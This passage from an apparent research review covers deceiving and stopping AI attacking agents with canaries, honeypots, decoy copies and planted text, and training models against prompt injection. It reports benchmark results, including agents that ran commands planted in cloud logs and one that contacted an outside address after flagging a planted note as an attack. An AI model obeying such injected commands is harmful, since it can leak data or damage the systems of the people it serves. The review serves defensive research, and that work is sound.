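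Tracebit also reports that the cost per completed objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10 on the six models with complete records, mostly because the models completed fewer objectives. The cost of an average run rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times, which a well-funded attacker could easily afford. Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts in parallel, and it considers keeping them from their objectives more valuable than raising their costs.

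#### What the figures leave out

The October results exclude refusals and provider blocks, so they can't be compared directly with those of Tracebit's July test of refusal triggers. The two studies also used different traps, largely different models and different measures of success. A refusal would help a defender in a real attack, but excluding refusals makes the October results a clearer measure of deception.

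The October study isn't a clean test of transfer to unseen models either, because the development process may have fitted the traps to some of the models in the final test. Tracebit describes an automated system in which an engineer builds a trap, gets a score within minutes, then adjusts or drops it. While building the system, Tracebit also found that agents sometimes spotted its fake Amazon environment and that its scoring software missed some completed attacks. It compares each trap with a control run that uses the same model, provider and prompt, which should limit how much these problems affect the comparison.

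### Sending the attacker to a copy

Several research systems try to keep an agent occupied with a decoy while the real target remains open. *AgentTrap* (2026) placed a fake entry point in a web application beside a real one with a known type of database flaw, and adapted its false replies to what the agent did. Across eight attacking agents, the attacker success rate fell only from 95.8% to 79.2%. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes AgentSnare as adding fake files and services during the attack, based on what the agent has already done. In a test of AgentSnare on 15 tasks, no agent exploited the real target. Both systems protect the target only while the agent keeps pursuing the decoy.

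Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, removed that condition by moving the attacker to an isolated copy of the application. Before any attack, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents study the application's source code. One lists up to ten places where an attack is likely, and the other designs decoy pages, fake entry points and fake credentials. If a visitor touches a decoy or sends attack traffic to one of the listed places, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to the copy. The copy has the same flaws but a fake secret, so the attacker can break into it without reaching anything real.

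The researchers designed the defence with Opus 4.8 as the attacker. On 40 web applications with known critical flaws, it cut real break-ins by Opus from 26 to 5. They then tested the defence against ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX is an attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions. It broke into 20 of the 40 applications without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 applications that the researchers had not used to design the defence, ARTEX's break-ins fell from 15 to none.

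In the defended runs, ARTEX's exploits often worked, but against decoy copies of the applications. It broke into the copies of 14 of the original 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router usually moved ARTEX to the copy early, after a median of six requests in the first set and five in the second.

This is the clearest held-out test in the research on false information, since the model, the harness and some of the applications were new. However, it was mostly the defence's arrangement that transferred, rather than the persuasiveness of any false information. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the router identified the attacker from attack traffic at a place the defence had predicted. In the other 23, ARTEX touched a fake entry point or another decoy first. Detecting attack traffic doesn't depend on deceiving the model, and an agent can't attack a web application without sending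 some. Roh and colleagues didn't compare their system with one that only blocked the same visitors, so we can't tell from the study how much the decoys added.

Routing was also easier than it would be in practice because each attacker reached the application through its own connection point, so the router never had to work out which requests belonged together. An intruder who changed addresses might start again on the real application as a new visitor. An attack can also succeed before the router identifies the attacker, as in the 5 break-ins by Opus. Each task had only one run in each condition, so it's unclear how much the results would vary if repeated.

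The fake secrets did depend on the attacker believing them, and the two attackers behaved very differently. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs with a honeypot, including 20 in which no exploit had worked. Opus never submitted one in 80 runs. The researchers collected the two attackers' answers in different ways and had asked Opus to note any decoys it saw, so the difference may not be due entirely to the model.

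ARTEX had no internal way to verify a statement, but it sometimes detected false information by checking it against other evidence. In one run, it concluded that a page couldn't be trusted because the page returned the same secret even for a connection that should have failed. These checks were inconsistent. In another run, ARTEX identified an administrator's password from a leaked file as a decoy when the login failed, but still reported the secret key from the same file as real.

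Getting ARTEX to touch a decoy was much easier. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that ARTEX ran 59 times in an Amazon cloud account and set off at least one canary decoy every time, usually within five minutes.

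## How models are trained to ignore instructions in data

AI developers are working harder to defeat embedded commands than any of the other three kinds of payload. They want a model to do what its developer and user ask, and to treat tool output as information to use in that work. For example, a model should use the flight price it finds on a web page, but it should not book the flight just because the page contains an instruction to do so.

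Applying this rule takes judgement, because people often ask a model to act on instructions in a file. An agent asked to install a program using its setup guide should follow the steps in the guide, but ignore an instruction for AI agents to upload the user's passwords. A model that ignored every command in its data couldn't install the program, so training needs examples of both instructions to follow and instructions to ignore.

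### Training against the worst case

The simplest injection hardening trains a model on a fixed collection of injections, and the model may learn to recognise that collection and little else. Adversarial training uses attacks made against the model itself. Let θ be the model's weights, *u* the instructions from the developer and user, *d* the data, and *y* a good answer to *u*. An attacker inserts a text δ, chosen from a set Δ of allowed attacks, into the data. The loss ℓ is high when the model follows δ instead of producing *y*. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

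min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(θ; *u*, *d* ⊕ δ, *y*) ]

where ⊕ means insertion and E is the average over many tasks. The inner maximum is a search for the injection that does the most damage to the current model. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that even this injection does little. The two steps alternate, because each improvement in the model calls for new attacks.

*Climbing the Hill* defines the attacker's half of the problem as maximizing an average score, where an attack scores 1 if the model carries out the injected task and 0 if it doesn't.

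Developers cannot solve the inner problem exactly because there are too many possible texts. In practice, the "maximum" is the best attack found by a search, and a better search may find attacks that were not used in training. The result also depends on which texts Δ contains. If they are all commands, the objective does not train the model to doubt false statements.

### Ranking instructions by source

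In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI attributed prompt injection to models giving a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They ranked the developer's system message highest, the user's messages next, and the output of outside tools lowest.

The researchers used two kinds of training examples. When instructions were compatible, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different priority levels and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. For web browsing and tool use, they made the simplifying assumption that the model should ignore any instruction in the results.

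They tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now outdated, but OpenAI still uses the ranking. Its Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, turned the ranking into a "chain of command" in which tool output has no authority unless a higher level grants it some. OpenAI also organises its robustness tests this way. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company calls an attack direct if a user tries to override higher-priority instructions and indirect if the instruction arrives in material from a tool. Anti-agent payloads are indirect, so the figures for direct attacks, which are usually more impressive, have little bearing on them.

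A developer can also state the ranking in the prompt without training the model, but this is a weaker defence than training. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, 2026) told Gemini 2.5 Pro that its system prompt had top priority. An automated attacker then tried to extract secrets from that prompt. The defence lasted 247 rounds of ten attacks each before a severe leak, compared with 49 rounds for a plain list of security rules. These were direct attacks, and each defence was tested in only one long run.

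### Marking data in the input

A ranking only helps if the model can tell the source of each piece of text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* points out that the markers showing this are part of the same stream of text. An attacker who could write a convincing marker into a web page could therefore pass off the text after it as a user message.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) closes this gap with a filter and a training method. The application puts the trusted instruction in one slot and the data in another, separated by reserved tokens. The filter deletes anything in the data that resembles those tokens, so only the application can mark the boundary. Chen and colleagues trained a model on examples in this format, some with an extra instruction in the data slot. In every example, the correct output answered only the trusted instruction.

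The filter stops forged markers, but the model still has to learn what the genuine ones mean. In the 2024 tests, StruQ blocked nearly all simple hand-written injections but did much worse against optimised ones.

### Preference training

StruQ trains the model to imitate good answers. *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, also trains it to avoid bad ones. Each SecAlign example has an input *x* that contains an injection, a preferred answer *y*⁺ that ignores the injection, and a rejected answer *y*⁻ that obeys it.

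For example, the user might ask for a one-sentence summary of a product review. The review describes a kettle that boils quickly but has a loose lid, and someone has added a request to name the longest river in Africa. The preferred answer is "The kettle boils quickly, but its lid is loose," and the rejected answer is "The Nile." A developer can produce such pairs automatically by inserting an instruction from one example in an ordinary training set into the data of another.

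SecAlign uses a standard loss called direct preference optimisation:

L = −log σ( β log[π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in probability.

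π equals π₀ at the start, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the kettle summary is twice as likely as before and "The Nile" is a thousand times less likely. With β at 0.1, the expression in the outer brackets is 0.1 × (0.69 + 6.91), or 0.76, and the loss falls to 0.38. Most of the improvement comes from making the bad answer less likely, which training by imitation doesn't do directly.

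Chen and colleagues reported that SecAlign reduced the success rates of a range of injections to below 10%, including some much more sophisticated than those in its training data. *Meta SecAlign* (2025) applied an improved version of the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and released the weights. It gave untrusted data its own message type, randomly placed injections at the beginning or end of the data, and used the original model's own answers as training targets so that hardening wouldn't change its writing style. *Claudini*'s optimised strings later forced the 70B version to output a chosen word in every test. The model's training didn't include the inner search in the min-max formula, so it had no way to produce strings like those.

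### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can't write enough good attacks by hand to train a large model, so they have begun to generate them automatically. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how its researchers used automated attacks to find injections that worked on Gemini. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on these injections to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's request. Many of the attacks were designed to make the model send out a user's private information.

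OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that work. OpenAI used that attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent and patch them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a drawback of alternating between attack and repair in safety training generally. The attacker specialises too much in exploits that no longer work, while the defender keeps falling behind new ones. The paper proposes training the attacker and defender at the same time.

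OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes doing this with a model, also called GPT-Red, that writes prompt injections. OpenAI used about as much computing power on it as on some of its largest post-training runs (post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant). In each practice scenario, GPT-Red controls one piece of what a defending model will read, such as part of a file, a web page banner, an email or a tool's output. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a failure that fits the scenario's definition of a successful attack. Defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so a defender gains little by doing nothing. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

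GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios copied from the public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. It hadn't trained on those scenarios. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to produce injections for training GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions for each production model since GPT-5.3. An early version discovered a class of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

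GPT-5.6 Sol also fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This rate makes the model look somewhat more robust than it is, because GPT-Red generated the attacks used to train it. A test with an attacker that had no part in the training is more informative.

### How well current models resist

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results from several outside attackers. The first test used 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions, run by the security company Gray Swan on 37 scenarios. Gray Swan had chosen these attacks because they worked on many earlier models. The coding test used Shade, an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade with longer training. In the computer-use test, where the model operates a screen, Shade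 had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. The browser test used attacks developed on the older Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts in each of 110 environments.

The table shows how often payloads succeeded against models that reason before answering, without Anthropic's extra filters for prompt injection. The figures are shares of all attempts, except in the second column.

| Model | Fixed attacks, one attempt | Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | Coding, earlier Shade | Coding, stronger Shade | Computer use | Browser |
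|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.3% | 56.9% | 0.07% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.7% | 86.9% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 0.18% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | 0.3% | 19.5% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

The fixed attacks succeeded against Opus 5 0.4% of the time on the first attempt, while the stronger Shade succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts. The model was the same in both tests, so most of the difference must come from the attacker and the scenarios. VentureBeat reported in February that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but the stronger Shade has since beaten newer models in nearly every coding scenario. Anthropic describes this attacker as highly permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and they risk being detected with each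 attempt.

The fixed attacks are closer to what a stranger could do. They had already transferred widely, but they almost never worked on these newer models. Other companies' models did worse on the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the most resistant of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the rest. Some of these models may have had additional filters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

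Progress is clearest in computer use. Shade succeeded against Opus 4.6 on 17.8% of first attempts and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Seven months later, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only 2 of 14 scenarios (14%), with 200 attempts at each.

However, the Fable figures don't always describe Fable, because an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a classifier detects material about hacking or biology. In the test with the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded only on those requests. Nearly nine in ten of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 must therefore have worked. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself and resisted the attack in every one, but the requests diverted by the classifier may have contained the most effective attacks. An intruder who runs an agent on Fable could often be using Opus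 4.8 without intending to.

The success rate of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests has fallen more slowly than that of direct ones. In the August tests that TechRepublic covered, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October, 2.87% of indirect attacks and 0.01% of direct ones succeeded on the newer GPT-6 Sol. These rates are averages over attempts in OpenAI's own test environments.

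Google's newest models also appear hard to hijack with the attacks in standard benchmarks. The security vendor PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, is the only known benchmark in which any attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon succeed. PromptArmor has an interest in presenting its test as the hardest.

Attackers who adapt to a model still succeed much more often. In *Climbing the Hill*, an automated attacker had ten attempts at each of 560 combinations of task and injection. It succeeded at least once on 93.8% of them against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6 Terra. Two established automated methods had scored zero on both models. The attacker also reached 47.3% on GPT-6 Luna, which it had never practised on.

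Luna had the lowest failure rate of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's tests, yet it did far worse than Terra against this attacker. The outside researchers used different tasks and a medium reasoning setting, which may explain part of the reversal. Even so, a difference of less than one percentage point in a developer's own tests is weak evidence of which model will better resist other attackers.

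#### Commands hidden in cloud logs

Few of these tests resemble an intrusion. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) comes closer, with agents that read a cloud system's logs and can run commands on it. In April, Shah tested eight models on 32 planted commands, five times each, such as commands to grant extra privileges or to download and run a program. The agents' instructions allowed them to investigate and fix problems. The table also shows how often each agent ran any command that Shah's software classed as dangerous, both with an injection present and on harmless logs.

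| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

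Results vary much more in the first column than in the companies' own tests, because the column includes older models and models from developers that have invested less in hardening. An attacker can target any of these models.

Models that did not run the exact planted command could still be influenced by the text around it. Sonnet never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials with poisoned logs and in none with harmless logs. The gap was larger for Kimi. Some of these commands were edited versions of the planted one. In one case, Gemini identified that a command would send data to a stranger, removed the stranger's address and ran the rest. Opus ran dangerous commands in 15.6% of trials with poisoned logs, but it did so about as often with harmless logs, so that rate is no evidence that the injections influenced it.

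The operator's instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. When Shah told the agents to report their findings without fixing anything, Llama's rate fell to 30.0% and no other model exceeded 1.9%.

### Effects on usefulness

A model that refuses most tasks would be very hard to hijack, so a robustness figure means little without a measure of usefulness. The early methods reduced usefulness only slightly, if at all. On Llama 3 8B, StruQ lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, by 4.5%, while SecAlign left it unchanged. Wallace and colleagues found that their model followed ordinary, compatible instructions about as well as before, but was more likely to refuse harmless requests written to resemble attacks.

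Google reported that hardening Gemini caused no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and also tested for excessive refusals, but its account of GPT-Red gives no figures for either.

The most likely harm from hardening is that a model ignores instructions in a file that the user wanted it to follow. Ordinary capability tests can miss this because most of them put the whole request in the user's message. A proper test would compare the model's performance before and after hardening on tasks such as installing a program from its setup guide. Developers probably limit this harm anyway, because customers would quickly notice a coding agent that ignored a project's documentation.

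Protections outside the model can have side effects too. Fable's classifiers are meant to prevent misuse, but in the coding tests they diverted requests to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. Its injection filter, which inspects tool output before the model acts, cut the stronger Shade's success rate on Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%.

### What the training data contain

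In the SecAlign pairs, the injection is a random instruction from another task. The model can learn that a request about African rivers doesn't belong in a kettle review, which is much easier than learning to spot a command that fits the task. Automated attackers produce subtler text, but it is still meant to make the model take an action. The Hacker News (2026) lists samples from OpenAI's work with GPT-Red, including injections meant to copy out an internal directory, make fraudulent payments, steal cloud credentials, turn off two-factor authentication and run an outside script. Gray Swan's benchmark also focuses on harmful actions that the user can't undo.

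Goals like these suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether the payment went through and reward the attacker and defender accordingly. It is much harder to write a check for whether a model relied too heavily on a log entry.

A command that looks like part of the job falls between these cases. In Shah's test, GPT-4o resisted a planted command with an obvious override message in all five trials. It ran another in all five because the log presented that command as the fix in a numbered company procedure. Devstral's stated reason for one such decision was that the logs documented the solution. The models treated a false statement about company procedure as ordinary information.

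The injection training that these companies and researchers describe seldom includes plausible false facts without any command. It also seldom includes passages about dangerous subjects meant only to make the model refuse, since developers teach refusal separately. However, OpenAI's defender models lose reward if they abandon their original task, so they would be penalized if GPT-Red tried a payload that made them stop.

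Adding false facts to the training would also require a different correct response. The model should ignore an injected command, but it should check whether a password is fake, because a model trained to disregard every password in a file couldn't use the real ones an administrator put there.

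## Whether hardening removes the defender's leverage

The training that protects an assistant from a stranger's email may also protect an intruder's agent from a defender's planted text. The argument for this is short:

1. Hardening teaches a model to ignore commands in tool output, whoever wrote them.
2. A defender's payload reaches the attacking agent as tool output.
3. So the better the hardening, the weaker the payload.

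This symmetry argument is mostly right for payloads that contain only a command. It is weaker for refusal triggers and weaker still for false information, although better models may detect false information for other reasons.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, define ideal hardening in a way that makes the argument exact. Let θ₀ be the original model and θ the hardened one. Let *c* be a context without an injection and *c̃* the same context with one. B stands for how the rest of the run turns out, meaning how often the model completes the user's task and how often it does what the injection wants. Ideal hardening achieves

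B_θ(*c̃*) = B_θ₀(*c*)

The hardened model behaves with the injection as the original model behaved without it. If an intruder is using θ and the injection is a defender's order to quit, the order has no effect. The equation doesn't depend on who wrote the injection or whether the user is honest.

However, hardening requires deciding which text counts as an injection. A fake password contains no command, so it belongs to the ordinary context *c*, where Dhouib and colleagues want the hardened model to behave as the original did. If the original model would have tried the password, a model hardened perfectly in this sense would too, and the fake password would be as effective as before.

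### How far the premises hold

Crude hardening comes closer than good hardening to teaching a model to ignore all commands in tool output. Dhouib and colleagues found that models hardened with earlier methods still used tool output as information but often did not act on its guidance. In one example, a user asked the model to change a password without further help. The original model fetched the verification code with its tools and changed the password. The hardened model stopped and asked the user for the code. An attacking agent with the same habit might abandon a break-in halfway, which would help the defender even without a payload.

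RAISED tries to fix this by training on tasks that the model can finish only by following legitimate guidance in tool output. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted injections, it cut the payload success rate on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by only one percentage point. An earlier method, SecAlign++, was as robust but lowered that share by seven points.

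A model trained this way learns to follow commands that serve its task, so it may still obey payloads like those of Mantis, which present the defender's command as the last step of the break-in. RAISED's training probably included few such payloads, because the model that wrote the training injections couldn't see the user's request. Nobody seems to have tried Mantis's wording on a model hardened with RAISED.

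The other premise, that the payload arrives as tool output, is true when the agent first reads it. Afterwards the text stays in the conversation, and the agent may copy it into its own notes. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, the hardened version of Llama 3.3 70B, in simulated workplaces. It carried out none of the planted commands that called for immediate action, but 11.8% of those meant for a later turn. The researchers argue that by then the model was treating the text as trusted conversation history. In the paper's comparison of defences, the unhardened Llama 3.3 carried out 34.3% of delayed commands, so hardening seems to have prevented most of these failures, although the two figures may come from different sets of runs.

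These commands were aimed at ordinary assistants. The result still matters for agents that carry out attacks, because an intrusion can take hundreds of turns, and by the end most of the agent's information about its target is in its conversation history.

### Embedded commands against current attacking agents

*Say Shibboleth* comes closest to testing this directly. The paper, co-written by Dario Pasquini and Giuseppe Ateniese, who had helped design Mantis, describes prompt injection as generally unreliable against frontier models. The researchers built a fake server that offered deployment credentials and compared two ways of learning which model an intruder's agent was using. One was an injection copied from a published benchmark. It was worded as a message from the user and asked the agent to post its model's name to an address on the server. The other was a connection protocol that required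 a model name before the server would open a session.

Claude Opus 5, two GLM models and two DeepSeek models attacked each version of the server three times. The two versions of the injection never got a model's correct name in 30 runs, while the protocol requirement got it in 14 of 15. Giving a name is harmless, and the same models gave theirs when the protocol required it, so they were probably reacting to the form of the message. All five models identified the injection as an injection during the attacks. In 12 of the 21 runs usable for this question, the agent then concluded that the server was a honeypot or trap, so a failed injection can also expose the decoy around it.

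The agents still posted to the address 27 times, sending empty messages, placeholder names or the false name that one version of the injection had called them. That might be enough for a defender who only wants a sign that an AI agent has read the injection.

Recognising a payload also doesn't guarantee resistance to it. In Shah's test of commands hidden in cloud logs, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged an injection in 80% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, yet Opus ran some of the planted commands and Sonnet ran none. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) planted a note on a disk with a request that an AI investigator contact an outside address. The model identified the note as a possible attack but contacted the address anyway. This was a single run on a small open model.

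Testing the same payload on successive versions of one model would provide better evidence about hardening, but the few available cases are hard to interpret. The February version of the AutoGuard study, Lee and Park's *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents* (2026), tested its automatically written stop text on GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. When the agent's job was to look for security holes in a website, GPT-4o refused in 90% of runs and GPT-5.1 in only 37%. The lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that the payload had become less effective, because the attacker success rate on GPT-5.1 fell from 46% without the text to zero with it. GPT-5.1 often discussed security in general terms and exploited nothing, which the study didn't count as a refusal.

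The study's results for plain orders to stop show no clear trend either. Lee and Park expected modern models to disregard such an order as an attempted jailbreak, and in the February version the order raised the refusal rate by less than eight percentage points. But in the later version, the plain order nearly always stopped GPT-5.2, so the wording or the test setup must have mattered more than any hardening OpenAI had added by then. GPT-5.2 predates OpenAI's training against GPT-Red, so this result may not apply to the models intruders use now.

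Hardening is also incomplete. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an automated attacker limited to 25 queries found working injections against Gemini Flash 3.6 in 6 of 80 cases, and models resisted stronger attackers less well. A defender could run the same kind of search on public models, but would still have to choose one fixed text to use against an unknown intruder.

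### Dangerous topics in data

A refusal trigger works because the model reacts to the trigger's subject, not because it obeys an instruction. Whether hardening weakens that reaction depends partly on how the defender words the trigger.

Some triggers are requests meant to provoke a refusal. Schneier describes Tracebit's context bombs as prompts that direct the attacking model to do something its guardrails forbid, such as giving instructions for making a biological weapon. The model refuses because it treats the request as addressed to it. A well-hardened model would recognise that the request came from a file and not from its user, so it could ignore the request and go on to the next secret in the store. Hardening could therefore plausibly weaken this type of trigger, even though no developer set out to do so.

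The outcome is less predictable for triggers that only mention a forbidden subject, because the injections used in adversarial training are nearly all commands. That training teaches the model to carry on with the user's task whatever turns up in the data, and this might extend to a passage about pathogens. Or the model might still react to the subject, because its safety training has to cover users who paste dangerous material into a file and ask for help with it.

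Providers have a stronger reason to keep their filters reacting to content marked as data. A filter can look for dangerous content without determining whose instructions the model is following. If it ignored everything marked as data, anyone could get a dangerous request past it by putting the request in a document. Providers' filters have blocked ordinary analysis of malware and attack logs.

Hardening could still indirectly affect filters that check only output. A filter that checks input processes the planted passage however the model responds, but an output-only filter can detect the passage only if the model repeats or discusses it. If a hardened model skipped the passage and wrote its next command, its output would contain nothing about biology. In the formula for refusal triggers given earlier, hardening would then reduce both *m*, the chance that the model refuses, and *f*, the chance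 that the filter stops the run.

So far there is little sign that hardening removes the defender's leverage. Tracebit reported in July that its two most capable attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also the most affected by context bombs. Kimi, the weakest at gaining full control, was the least affected. Claude models have done well in most injection tests, but that resistance didn't protect Opus from text about biology. However, some of the context bombs consisted partly of an embedded command. Hardening would probably weaken that part first, and Tracebit hasn't published how much of the effect would remain without it.

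### Facts the agent needs

The usual reply to the symmetry argument is that an agent can't ignore what it reads on its target and still attack it, because it needs that information to choose its next step. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), says that once a system puts untrusted data into a model's input, "the untrusted data influences the output".

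Breitinger and colleagues also point out that current defences against injection assume an attack arrives as an instruction, which they try to isolate or detect. One detector, for example, gives the model its own instruction and raises an alarm if the data makes the model abandon that instruction. A false statement that contains no instruction wouldn't set off the alarm.

The protocol requirement in *Say Shibboleth* asked for the same information as the injection, but agents had to meet it to get the credentials they were seeking. In the runs that the researchers could assess, no agent treated the requirement as hostile during the attack, and only 2 of 9 raised it afterwards when asked. Hardened models are supposed to keep working towards their user's goal, and here that meant providing the information.

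The counter-reply is that a model can check facts instead of ignoring them. In another of Breitinger and colleagues' demonstrations, a seized disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a planted note stating that software had identified the animals as triceratops. The note combined this false claim with a command to discard the old label. Without a way to view the pictures, gemma-4-12b reported that the disk contained no rhinos. When the researchers gave it a viewing tool, it reported that the note contradicted the photographs. Across the researchers' wider tests, planted notes misled larger models less often.

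Breitinger and colleagues also cite a study that tested eight AI code reviewers on code with added comments claiming it had already passed an audit. The comments didn't significantly change the reviewers' verdicts. A reviewer can see the code and judge the claim for itself, much as the model could once it saw the photographs.

Developers may begin to train for this kind of judgement. OpenAI's *designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and it describes the problem as resisting "misleading or manipulative content", which is broader than spotting a malicious string. If hardening comes to include that, a defender's lies will be less likely to work, even when they are false facts rather than injected commands. An attacker can also supply some of the judgement in the prompt. *Say Shibboleth* reports that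 the Rouxii attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed specific clues, compared with 19% without them.

As agents get better at judging claims, lies that steer them away from real targets should lose their effect sooner than canary passwords do. An agent usually has to use a canary password to check it, which raises the alarm. But to check a false warning about a real weakness, the agent has to attack that weakness, which is what the warning was meant to prevent.

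Suspicion also hinders the attacker. In research before its July study, Tracebit found that warning an agent about possible deception made it significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. A model that doubts everything it reads will probably be harder to fool, but it may also pass over real credentials.

### The experiment that would settle it

There is no known controlled test of defensive payloads before and after hardening. Most of the evidence compares different models, which vary in much more than hardening.

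Greater capability can make a model more or less vulnerable. A more capable model may be better at recognising a trick, but it may also be better at finding the decoy and understanding what the planted text asks for. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B carried out 13.4% of immediate commands, while the 70B model from the same generation carried out 0.1%. For delayed commands the order reversed, with 18.6% for the 8B model and 26.1% for the 70B. Anyone who tested only one type of command and generalised to the other would have been wrong about which model was more vulnerable.

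Newer models are also better attackers. In Tracebit's tests of 26 models, agents rarely gained extra privileges with early releases but routinely did with several newer ones. A newer model may reach its goal more often when a payload is present just because it reaches its goal more often in general.

The solution is to test one base model with hardening on and off. Meta-SecAlign-70B makes this possible because it is a small add-on to the weights of Llama 3.3 70B. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an even simpler method. Putting a few special tokens before the input makes the model about as resistant as training would, and leaving them out restores the original behaviour.

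Researchers would run both versions as attacking agents, with the same harness and instructions, against the same practice systems. They would separately test a plain order to stop, a refusal trigger, a false fact and a token mine, and compare each with harmless text of the same length in the same place. The controls could follow *Optional Traps*, which separates attacks that failed because the defender had removed a real weakness from attacks that failed because of deception. A hardening test needs a similar distinction, because hardening itself may make an agent worse at breaking in. The researchers should also choose the payloads using a third model, so that the wording doesn't favour either version, and record whether each agent read the payload.

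Let *a*₀ and *a*ₚ be the attacker success rates of the original model without and with a payload, and *h*₀ and *h*ₚ the same rates for the hardened model. The protection that the defender loses to hardening is

(*a*₀ − *a*ₚ) − (*h*₀ − *h*ₚ)

Suppose the payload cuts the original model's success rate from 60% to 20% and the hardened model's from 50% to 45%. Hardening has then reduced the payload's effect from 40 percentage points to 5, a loss of 35 points for the defender. Comparing only the runs with a payload (20% and 45%) would put the loss at 25 points, because it leaves out the hardened model's lower success rate without a payload. With 100 runs in each of the four conditions, the 95% margin of error on the 35 points would be about 19 points either way, which is precise enough to detect a large loss but not a small one.

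If the symmetry argument is right, hardening should greatly weaken the order to stop and barely affect the false fact or the token mine. The refusal trigger is the hardest to predict, and running both models privately would show how much of the effect comes from the model alone, without a filter. But Llama 3.3 is a weak attacker by current standards, and SecAlign's training didn't include a search for the strongest attacks. Only the large AI companies could run the same experiment on frontier models, by saving a copy of a model before its injection training and comparing it with the finished version.

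### Who gains from hardening

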